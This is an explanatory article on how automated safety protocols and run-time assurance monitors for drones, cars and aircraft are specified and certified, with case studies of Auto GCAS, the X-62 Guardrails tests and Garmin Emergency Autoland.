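# Automated Safety Protocols for Autonomous Systems: How They Are Specified and Assured

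## What a safety protocol is and how its safety is argued

An automated safety protocol is a rule built into a machine that detects a dangerous situation and responds without waiting for a person. For example, it can make a fighter jet pull up before it reaches the ground, a train brake when it exceeds its speed limit, or a driverless car come to a stop. Such rules are older than computers (a lift that cannot move while its doors are open follows one), but what they supervise has changed. Engineers call the pilot, program or AI system that normally decides what a machine does its primary controller. When that controller is a large neural network, nobody can inspect it and conclude that it will never do anything dangerous, and much of the argument for the machine's safety then has to rest on the protocol.

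### The parts of a protocol

A safety protocol defines a hazard, a trigger, a fallback action, a safe state and a release condition. When a small drone loses its radio link, for example, the hazard is that the drone is flying and nobody on the ground can command it. The trigger is a measurable condition that indicates the hazard, usually a gap in the "heartbeat", a short message that the drone should receive at regular intervals. The fallback action is what the drone then does, such as flying home. That action ends in the safe state, in which the drone is on the ground at the take-off point with its motors off and can stay there without harming anyone. The release condition determines when normal operation may resume.

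Each part involves a choice, including the fallback action and the timeout. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for an open-source autopilot, ranks fallback actions by severity: a warning, holding position, returning, landing, stopping the motors, and "flight termination", which can release a parachute. If two triggers fire together, the drone takes the more severe action. Drone manufacturer DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a default of 60 seconds without a telemetry link before the aircraft turns back. At 20 m/s, a drone covers 1.2 km in that time. For the link that carries the pilot's stick movements, PX4 recommends a short timeout, because the drone keeps flying on the last stick position it received until the timeout expires.

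The release condition gets the least attention and causes its own problems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes unlatched protocols, which return control as soon as the dangerous condition clears, from latched ones, which keep control until some further condition holds. Suppose a drone with an unlatched protocol loses its link at the edge of radio range. It turns for home, regains the link after fifty metres, resumes its outward flight, and loses the link again. Engineers call this repeated switching chatter. With a latched protocol, the drone would fly all the way home, or wait for an operator to investigate and release it.

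People can enter the process by override, escalation or handover. In an override, a person cancels, blocks or replaces what the protocol does. PX4, for example, holds the drone in place for a set number of seconds before most fallback actions, during which the operator can take over by switching flight mode but not by moving the sticks. In an escalation, the machine passes a decision to a person because it cannot or is not allowed to make it alone. A drone whose landing site is blocked might send the operator a request for another, and it may keep flying itself while it waits. In a handover, a person who was monitoring the flight takes control. All three need a working link between person and machine, so the protocol must be able to finish without human help if the drone loses every link.

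### From a hazard to a written rule

Designers find such rules by hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a machine can cause harm. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarizes the steps from the method's handbook. Analysts define the purpose of the analysis, draw the system as control loops, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and then work out scenarios that would lead to loss. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, does harm when given, comes too early, too late or out of order, or lasts too long or stops too soon.

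Asking those questions about the command "return to base" reveals different problems. If the command never comes, the drone flies on with nobody in charge. If it comes while a crane stands on the straight line home, the drone hits the crane. If it comes late, the drone may not have enough battery to get back. If it stops too soon, a single stray heartbeat can send the drone back out. Each finding becomes a constraint on the design. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) does this for a test aircraft under neural-network control, where the hazard "aircraft loses control" becomes the constraint that the aircraft shall maintain control. Rewording a hazard as a constraint is almost mechanical. The analysis contributes the list of hazards, and it produces no constraint for a hazard that nobody thought of.

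Safety requirements can also depend on where a system is used. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning. A drone that loses its signal has to retrace its path, and the hazards include flying too close to the rock and, at worst, starting a fire or an explosion.

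Once the rule is known, it needs exact wording. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) states its rule as a contract, which pairs assumptions with a guarantee. Its assumptions are that the monitor has power and the communication hardware is active. Its guarantee is that if the time since the last heartbeat exceeds a timeout, or the signal-to-noise ratio falls below a minimum, the monitor marks communication as failed and switches the drone to return-to-base. The exact wording makes two gaps visible. The contract doesn't cover a drone whose radio board has burnt out, even though that drone has also lost its link, and it includes no release condition.

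To let a computer check such a rule during flight, engineers write it in a formal language. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually within a given interval" to ordinary logic. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, translate a flight rule, that after a take-off command the aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds, as

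always ( command = takeoff → eventually[0,40] altitude ≥ 600 )

With a five-second timeout, the heartbeat rule becomes "always eventually[0,5] heartbeat". Without the interval, the formula requires only that another heartbeat will come at some time, so no observer could ever detect a violation, since the next heartbeat might still be on its way.

Stream languages work on the sensor values themselves. In RTLola, which Schirmer (2026), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses for drones, the trigger for the lost link takes four lines (the numbers are illustrative):

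```
input heartbeat: UInt32
input snr: Float32
trigger @1Hz heartbeat.aggregate(over: 5s, using: count) < 1 "Link lost"
trigger @1Hz snr.aggregate(over: 3s, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0) < 6.0 "Weak signal"
```

Once a second, the monitor counts the heartbeats of the past five seconds and raises an alarm if there were none, so the alarm comes five to six seconds after the last heartbeat. The last line averages the signal-to-noise ratio over three seconds so that a momentary dip does not send the drone home. If no reading arrives, it sets the average to zero, which raises the alarm. With a default of 100, a failed receiver would look like a perfect signal.

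Schirmer compares a three-line RTLola rule about altitude with a hand-written equivalent, which takes about forty lines and a separate timer thread. A computer can also work out in advance how much memory many such RTLola monitors will need. However, no single language covers every kind of rule, most of the tools are academic, and engineers have to learn them. A formal rule can also be precise but wrong. Schirmer applied a tool for proving properties of specifications to existing avionics monitors and found critical, previously unknown bugs.

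### Having hit nothing and being able to stop

A trigger has to fire while the fallback action can still work. Suppose a car is driving at a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 m. A protocol that starts braking 30 m from the wall has a clear trigger, but even under full braking the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

Hobbs and colleagues give the general form. A machine's state is the list of numbers that describe it, here the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment; for the car, every state with d ≥ 0. The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the machine can stay within the rules for all future time, given what its controls can do. For the car driving at the wall this means

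d − v²/2a ≥ 0

At 30 m the left side is −10, so the car is outside the safe set. Better brakes enlarge the safe set. At 8 m/s² the stopping distance is 25 m, and the same car would be safe at 30 m. A delay shrinks the safe set because the car keeps moving before it brakes. If the system takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 m, and with the original brakes the trigger must fire at 50 m.

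Few machines allow such a simple formula. The alternative is to choose a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and have the onboard computer repeatedly simulate it from the current state. The state is safe if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a backup set, a small group of states that designers already know to be safe indefinitely. A car's backup set is the states in which it is standing still. An aeroplane cannot stand still, so its backup set may be a circle it can keep flying, and a spacecraft's may be a set of safe orbits. This approach can handle complicated machines, but it depends on a forecast that gets less accurate the further ahead it reaches.

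The drone faces a similar problem with its battery. If it is four kilometres from home with enough charge to fly three, it can no longer get back, even though it is flying normally. By default, PX4 starts a return when it estimates that the remaining charge is just enough for the trip. This is the stopping-distance rule applied to battery charge instead of road.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance uses a monitor that can check whether a backup manoeuvre still works without knowing why the primary controller issues a command. The monitor receives the machine's state and the primary controller's proposed command. If the command would leave the machine in the safe set, it passes through unchanged; otherwise, the system corrects it or replaces it with the backup. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets away from the ground, works this way with a human pilot as the primary controller.

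The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist now at the University of Illinois, developed with colleagues in the 1990s. It was originally meant to let engineers update a controller while the system was running, without endangering the plant if the new software failed. In 2001, Sha described the principle as using simplicity to control complexity. For example, a fast, unproven program can sort a list, and a simple checker can then check the result. If the check fails, a slow method that has been proved correct sorts the list instead, so the list ends up sorted whatever the fast program does.

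*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, proves the same thing for driverless cars. The system outputs either an action that has passed the safety check or the fallback action. Every output is safe if the check never passes an unsafe action, the car starts in a state where a safe fallback exists, each fallback leads to another such state, and the safety software is working within the conditions it was designed for. The proof is a short case analysis that does not involve the neural network. Engineers can therefore check the monitor even when they cannot check the primary controller. The monitor's task does not grow as the controller gets more complicated, and a new version of the controller does not require a new proof. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should raise confidence in a system, but does not excuse having no confidence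 in the primary controller.

In aviation the design has a standard, ASTM F3269, which ASTM International first published in 2017. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a function safe at design time. It allows a human to be either the function under supervision or the one who recovers the aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain its parts in their paper *ASTM F3269*. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, and a switch passes control to one of the recovery functions. For every condition in which the complex function is meant to operate, designers must show that they have a monitor able to detect the problem and a recovery function able to deal with it. If either is missing, they must build it or forbid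 operation in that condition.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold, and the assumptions about sensors are the obvious ones to fail. Bansal and colleagues build on a laser-based obstacle detector that is proven to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a low object far ahead, and the car's provably safe speed has to account for this.

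The model of the machine can be wrong too. The 40 m stopping distance assumes braking at 5 m/s². On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car needs 200 m, and a monitor that still uses the old figure will let it get too close to stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Designers can plan for a range of behaviour, but this makes the safe set smaller.

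Timing is also part of the model. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate how fast a monitor must respond when one motor of a six-rotor drone fails and the drone starts to roll. They report a limit of 80 to 150 milliseconds before the tilt reaches 30 degrees, and set a target of 100 milliseconds. With their example figures, their formula gives a limit of about 93 milliseconds, so the target is slightly too slow for that drone. They describe the target as a value to verify on real hardware.

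The backup also has to work. A drone must know where home is to fly there, so one that loses its link and its satellite position together cannot return. Giacomossi and colleagues have a separate contract that requires landing when positioning becomes unreliable, and a ranking like PX4's would give landing priority over returning home, though whether landing is safe depends on what is below the drone.

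Designers could guard against all of this by making the protocol trigger early and often, but unnecessary interventions, or nuisance activations, can interfere with a system's normal operation. Bansal and colleagues report that an earlier design, which could only respond with a full stop, degraded a car's driving considerably even when the neural network had made no mistake. The tolerable number of nuisance activations varies by system. It is acceptable for lift doors to reopen needlessly many times a day, since the alternative is closing on someone. Hobbs and colleagues use the same example and conclude that each system needs its own study of acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections.

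### Integrity levels

Some protocols need more rigour than others. An integrity level is a grade that sets how often a safety function may fail and how strictly its makers must develop it. Aviation bases the grade on the severity of the worst consequence of a failure. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues list four development assurance levels, A to D, in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*. Giacomossi and colleagues attach failure rates to the same severities for a search-and-rescue swarm.

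| Severity | Assurance level | Target rate per flight hour | Example from the drone swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | below 1 in a billion | several drones collide |
| Hazardous | B | below 1 in 10 million | one drone crashes out of control |
| Major | C | below 1 in 100,000 | loss of the command link |
| Minor | D | below 1 in 1,000 | the swarm misses the person it is looking for |

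Run-time assurance mostly shifts this burden to the monitor. The AI planner in the swarm can stay at level D because a level B monitor stands between it and the flight controls. As Torens and colleagues stress, the monitor must meet the highest level that the supervised function would have needed. Redundancy also shifts the burden. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together about once in 100 million hours. This calculation holds only if the channels really are independent, and a shared power supply or software bug can take out both at once.

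Under European rules, the requirements for a drone also depend on where it flies. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of a drone that crashes once every thousand hours. Nobody would certify it as an aircraft, but flying it over empty land may be acceptably safe. A risk assessment therefore assigns the planned operation one of six levels, SAIL I to VI, and the drone must meet stricter requirements at higher levels.

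### What testing can show

Evidence that a system meets such a target comes from proofs, simulations, physical tests and service records. A proof covers every case in the model but nothing outside it. A simulation can run through millions of situations, but they are only as realistic as the simulator. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation until a physical testbed revealed gaps. Physical tests and service records involve the real machine, but time limits how much evidence they can provide.

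Simple arithmetic shows how severe that limit is. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of running t hours without one is e^(−λt), the standard reliability function, which also appears in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Suppose a system has run for n hours without failure. A high failure rate would make such a clean record unlikely, so one can ask how high λ could be before the chance of the record drops to 5%:

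e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n hours without a failure. Demonstrating the 1-in-100,000 target in the table therefore takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months for a hundred drones flying continuously. Demonstrating one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours, or 34 years for ten thousand aircraft flying continuously. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those of real use and that the system doesn't change, so strictly, a software update restarts the count.

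Testing alone therefore cannot establish the strictest levels, and designers have to argue from the system's structure. They rely on a monitor simple enough to prove correct, redundant channels, and tests of the assumptions that connect the proof to the machine. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate that their swarm could meet its 1-in-10-million target if the monitor catches more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults. This requirement comes from a reliability model, and no measurement yet shows that any monitor meets it. They leave the hardware, the formal verification and the flight tests to future work.

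### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The 2026 United Nations rules for driverless vehicles legally require one. For the drone, the top claim might be that losing the radio link over farmland will not lead to an uncontrolled crash more than once in ten million flight hours. Narrower claims support the top claim, and they rest on different kinds of evidence. A proof can show that the monitor's code matches the written rule. Flights with the radio deliberately switched off can show that the trigger fires, simulations in strong headwinds can support the claim that the battery always lasts long enough to fly home, and fleet records can show how often links drop in practice. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately, for instance by asking whether the headwind simulations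 included an old battery.

A safety case applies only to the environment it specifies. An argument for farmland does not carry over to a mine, where the drone has no satellite position and must find its way back between walls. The mine-inspection project that Farrell and colleagues describe needed its own hazard analysis and evidence. They consider the assurance of autonomous systems in general an unresolved problem, mainly because sophisticated decision-making in a complex environment makes behaviour hard to predict.

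## Aircraft that take control when the pilot does not respond

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software on American fighter jets that flies the aircraft away from the ground when a crash is seconds away. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground, often because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. In *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Earlier systems warned pilots of approaching ground, but a warning only helps a pilot who can hear it and respond.

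### Pulling up at the last moment

Auto GCAS predicts the path that the jet would follow if it began to pull out now. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to an open-source version called openGCAS, describes how a monitor then looks up the height of the ground along that path in an onboard terrain database. As long as the predicted recovery clears the ground, the pilot still has time to pull out, and the system does not intervene. It would be simpler to extend the aircraft's current path and check whether it meets the ground, but fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, for example when they practise strafing, and such a system would keep interrupting them.

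The system triggers as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. According to Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the autopilot then rolls the jet abruptly upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until it is clear of the terrain. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, writes that the system then returns control to the pilot. The protocol is therefore unlatched, in the previous section's terms.

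How late the system can wait depends on how hard the aircraft pulls. If a jet dives at an angle γ and a constant speed V, and then pulls n times the force of gravity with its wings level, the height it loses before it flies level is

(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull costs about 290 metres and a 2 g pull about 1,050 metres. Each second spent rolling upright first costs another 140 metres. A system limited to 2 g would therefore have to act more than three times as high, and it would interrupt many dives that the pilot was about to end safely.

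According to Edwards Air Force Base, where much of the testing took place, the pilot can end the recovery at any time. Pilots who realize they no longer know which way is up can also start a recovery themselves, using the Pilot Activated Recovery System.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its three requirements from highest to lowest priority: "do no harm", "do not interfere", and prevent collisions. In Shapiro's account, "do no harm" means that the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or endanger either. "Do not interfere" means that pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation without the system stepping in.

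A sensor fault illustrates the first ranking. If the attitude sensor wrongly shows an inverted jet as upright, a 5 g pull takes it into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's guide therefore has the system switch itself off when it cannot verify its attitude data. A pilot who passes out while it is off will get no help, but leaving it on could kill a pilot who was in no danger.

Avoiding interference with the pilot takes priority over protection because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 99% of ground collisions but annoys pilots so much that they fly with it on only half the time, while another would prevent 90% and always stays on. If pilots are equally likely to get into trouble with the system on or off, the first version prevents about half of all collisions and the second prevents 90%. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision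 Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, accordingly rank preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle*, recount that pilots quickly tuned out or disabled older warning systems because false alarms were so frequent.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. They found that test pilots trusted the system when it avoided nuisance activations, when it recovered the aircraft much as a pilot would, and when training let them verify its reliability. Test pilots see far more of a system's development than the squadron pilots who later fly with it, so that kind of training may be harder to reproduce in ordinary service. The instructor in the 2016 rescue described below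 had been briefed on Auto GCAS, but told Thuloweit that he hadn't really thought about how much testing went into keeping it from interfering.

### Flight tests and rescues

Auto GCAS took a long time to reach service. Shapiro reports that it worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed those data and found that the study had counted accidents without accounting for hours flown. Once he added flying hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, and few resulted from combat or mechanical failure.

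The development tests ended in 2010 with the 103rd flight, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 2,000 for the same project, perhaps because it includes recoveries that pilots started themselves. By the rule of three, 1,670 successes put the failure rate below about one in 550 recoveries, provided that the tests resembled real emergencies. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works once it starts, but weaker evidence that the system will start it when the aircraft is in an unusual attitude over badly mapped ground.

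The best-known rescue took place over Arizona on 5 May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and the turn became a dive. In the reconstruction by Hobbs and colleagues, the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" as the jet passed 12,500 feet and again at 11,000, at about the time an automatic cockpit voice called out "altitude, altitude". The student did not respond. At about 9,000 feet, as the instructor called a third time, Auto GCAS took over, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

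At first the instructor did not know what had saved the student. He told Shapiro that the student might have woken up in time to pull out. They learned that the student had lost consciousness and that the system had engaged only when they watched the head-up display recording after the flight. The student, call sign Ocho, told Thuloweit that he woke to the word "recover", was confused for a second, saw the ground approaching fast and pulled. The automatic recovery had already begun by then. According to Lockheed Martin, he added to the pull as he regained consciousness.

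Calling this a save is a claim about what would have happened without the system, and no recording can settle that. An Auto GCAS activation is not enough evidence. A pilot can pull harder than 5 g, so a conscious pilot may still have time to recover when the system steps in. The argument is strong in Ocho's case, because Shapiro puts the time left at less than four seconds, and Ocho was unconscious for part of it and confused for part of it. It would be much weaker for a distracted pilot who was about to look up. An observer might not be able to tell a rescue of that pilot from a nuisance activation.

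Published counts of saves have risen. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited Auto GCAS with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed case in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin gives the highest, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither of these two totals is dated. According to Shapiro, the Air Force expected in 2016 that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet, so the system passed that forecast within about six years of entering service. Either the forecast was too cautious or some of the saves would have ended well anyway, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

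Comparing ground collisions per flying hour before and after the Air Force fitted the system would avoid most of these judgements, but Mapes found this kind of figure missing in 2003. The closest substitute is a statement in the FAA VAIL Project's guide that the F-16 had had no such accidents since it received Auto GCAS more than eight years earlier. The guide does not list crashes or give the hours flown. Its claim also depends on the start date, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had just begun to install the system. The magazine does not say whether either jet had it. A count would also have to include any equipped jet that crashed while the system was off, because the system is designed to be able to switch itself off.

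### Adapting the system to light aircraft

Small private aircraft have a far worse safety record than airliners. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2% of fatal accidents in these aircraft, or about 110 deaths a year in the United States. A light aircraft can't use a fighter's recovery because it has too little power to climb steeply over a ridge, but it flies slowly enough to turn in a small space. The NASA-designed system that Hook and colleagues evaluated therefore predicts three recoveries at once: a climb straight ahead and climbing turns to the left and right.

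The system chooses between its possible escape maneuvers by a rule called "last man standing". In a narrowing valley, it might first predict that a climb straight ahead would come too close to the terrain, and then that a left turn would too. It still does nothing, because a right turn would keep the aircraft far enough away. It takes control only when the right turn is about to become unsafe as well, and then it flies that turn. This leaves the pilot in control for as long as possible, and the system needs no separate method for choosing the best escape.

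Hook and colleagues tested protection and nuisance separately, in work sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. To test protection, they simulated a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, in more than 60,000 randomly generated conditions. The protection rate was 98.45% overall, and was highest for right turns (98.78%) and lowest for left turns (96.61%). In many of the failures, the aircraft was close to its stalling speed over very mountainous ground and had little ability to climb or turn.

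A test for unnecessary takeovers replayed real flights through the software, using position reports that Cessna 172s broadcast around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021. Over 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours, the system would have taken control 6,757 times. About 34% of the segments had at least one activation.

That is two activations an hour. The US fatal accident rate for such flying was 0.98 per 100,000 hours in 2019. If the system could prevent 26.2% of those accidents, it would activate more than 700,000 times for every fatal accident it prevented. This estimate is rough, since Van Nuys may have more training flights than most places, but no plausible correction would make the activation rate acceptable to pilots.

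Most of the activations happened close to runways, where a normal landing can look much like an imminent crash. The software ignores danger inside a rectangle drawn around each known runway. When Hook and colleagues turned this feature off for one month's flights, activations rose from 1,819 to 3,482. Activations still occurred with the feature on because pilots practising repeated landings often strayed outside the rectangle on their approach, satellite positioning errors placed other aircraft outside it, and some pilots landed on strips missing from the database. An unexpected pull-up just before landing could itself be dangerous.

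The replay method has its own errors. Position reports do not include bank angle, so Hook and colleagues had to estimate it from the flight path, and they left out the wind. Some activations came from false altitude readings, and some were justified, such as those during practice emergency landings. Even so, the two halves of the study suggest that the system could trigger later without losing much protection, because most recoveries in the simulations began with a comfortable gap between the aircraft and the ground.

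Results were more favourable in a real aircraft. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports on 53 test flights, totalling 61.3 hours, with another version of NASA's software connected to a commercial autopilot. The software avoided terrain in re-creations of past fatal crashes and caused few nuisance activations, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in it. Even with no nuisance activations, 61.3 hours of flight would only show a rate below about one in 20 hours.

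LeClair and colleagues use their experience to propose how regulators could certify such a system. They separate three kinds of activation. A warranted one clears a real threat at the point where a pilot would need unusual skill or a very hard pull to escape. A nuisance activation comes from a system that is working as designed but acts too early, for a predictable reason. An erroneous activation has no obvious reason or comes from a fault, such as a mountain in the database that does not exist. The distinction matters because an erroneous activation can create a danger of its own, especially in cloud, where the pilot must check other instruments to find out whether the mountain is real. Their proposal therefore requires a way for the pilot to disconnect the system immediately. It also sets these limits:

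| Event | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation in cruise, at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuisance activation during continuous low flight in mountains | 1 in 10 |
| Failure to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, en route | 1 in 100,000 |

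These limits are looser than aviation normally allows for failures this serious. LeClair and colleagues defend them with a risk ratio, which divides the collision risk with the system by the risk without it. For example, a fleet might have 100 ground collisions without the system and 25 with it: 20 in circumstances outside the system's design, 3 because the recovery fails, and 2 because the system steers a safe aircraft into the ground. The ratio is then 0.25, meaning a net reduction of three-quarters. The table sets a stricter limit for erroneous activations than for failed recoveries because they cause crashes in aircraft that would otherwise have landed safely, whereas a failed recovery involves an aircraft already in danger.

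### Sharing control between pilot and computer

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until the last moment and then takes over completely. This suits a jet about to hit a hill, but it is less suitable for a limit that pilots want to fly close to for minutes at a time, such as the edge of a permitted area, because the computer would repeatedly take control and give it back.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested an alternative on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force and Lockheed Martin modified for experiments with automated flight. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

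u = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

Here u is the command that the aircraft receives and λ is the computer's share of control, between 0 and 1. The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. The computer repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin h that would remain to any limit along the way. It then sets

λ = e^(−βh)

where β determines how sharply the computer's share rises near the limit. If h reaches zero or less, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

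Suppose a pilot is pushing the nose down towards a minimum altitude, and β is 0.01 per foot. With a margin of 500 feet, λ is below 0.01 and the pilot notices nothing. At 100 feet, λ is 0.37. If the pilot commands 0.5 g and the backup commands 1.5 g, the aircraft receives 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 1.5 = 0.87 g. At about 70 feet, λ reaches one half and the blended command is 1 g, at which the descent stops getting steeper. If the pilot pulls away from the limit, the margin grows and the computer's share shrinks, so the system needs no separate release condition.

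As the margin shrinks to zero, the blend becomes the backup manoeuvre, which is assumed to be able to keep the aircraft within its limits from that point. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the pilot commands, as in other forms of run-time assurance.

In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, with instructions to try to break the limits. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet. Guardrails held both limits, and the pilot kept some share of control throughout. In another test, the pilot flew towards an invisible boundary. The computer banked the jet until it was flying alongside the boundary, then resisted about 25 seconds of hard roll commands towards the forbidden side. Later tests combined the boundary with altitude and g limits, and in one of them the pilot repeatedly tried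 to break the limits for ten minutes.

Singletary and colleagues set a range of 0.2 to 4 g, but the measured force went outside it by fractions of a g. They nevertheless count all 14 test points as successes and state that Guardrails satisfied the prescribed constraints in every test. The overshoots were small and far below what the pilot was demanding, but they show that an aircraft can break a limit even when a proof about its model is correct. Guardrails enforced this limit by refusing to command more than 4 g. That is enough in the mathematical model, where the force approaches the commanded value smoothly and cannot pass it, but the real jet's controls respond in a more complicated way. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin to the command or modelling the controls in more detail.

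Other simplifications could matter more in a real emergency. The model treats the jet as a single point with its nose always aligned with its direction of travel, and it ignores wind and changes in speed. But the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests, and a slower aircraft is less able to turn or pull up, which the backup relies on it to do. Singletary and colleagues cite theoretical work that derives practical guarantees for complicated robots from equally crude models, and successful uses on drones and walking machines. They argue that these results carry over to their jet, but they do not work out how large the model's errors could be.

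The tests also left some ordinary questions about performance. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down as the computer's share of control rose and fell. Giving the computer a larger share would reduce this but also weaken the pilot's authority, which the team had chosen to protect. Guardrails also began to act rather far above the lower limit. The tests took place miles above the desert, against limits that existed only in software, and with a human at the controls, although VISTA can also fly under an AI pilot. Fourteen successes are also compatible with a failure rate of almost one in five.

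### Emergency Autoland

Auto GCAS gives control back within seconds, which helps only if someone in the cockpit can fly. If no one can, for example because the pilot has had a heart attack, the aircraft has to land itself. Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, introduced Emergency Autoland for this purpose in 2019. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does not interact with the aircraft for a certain time, or if the cabin loses pressure, since people at high altitude soon pass out without oxygen. The system's safe state is an aircraft stopped on a runway. To reach it, the system picks an airport, flies there, announces itself by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

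Certifying a system that takes control when the pilot does not respond involves the same trade-off as certifying Auto GCAS. LeClair and colleagues expect regulators to accept less redundancy in a system that acts only when a catastrophe is already likely, and they cite Emergency Autoland as a precedent.

Garmin's Autoland first activated outside testing on 20 December 2025, while both pilots were conscious. They were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. They put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency system engaged as designed. They could have retaken control, but Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that they chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport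 near Denver.

The operator's chief executive told AIN that the crew left the system on because they were in cloud, in icing conditions, over mountains, and did not know why the pressure had failed. The executive also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems. The crew could not keep the automatic flying without the rest of the emergency procedure, so they left everything on and stood ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The system had detected a real loss of pressure, which is deadly when it incapacitates the pilots. Both pilots were still capable of flying but judged the system the safer choice, whereas the usual worry is that pilots will reject automation.

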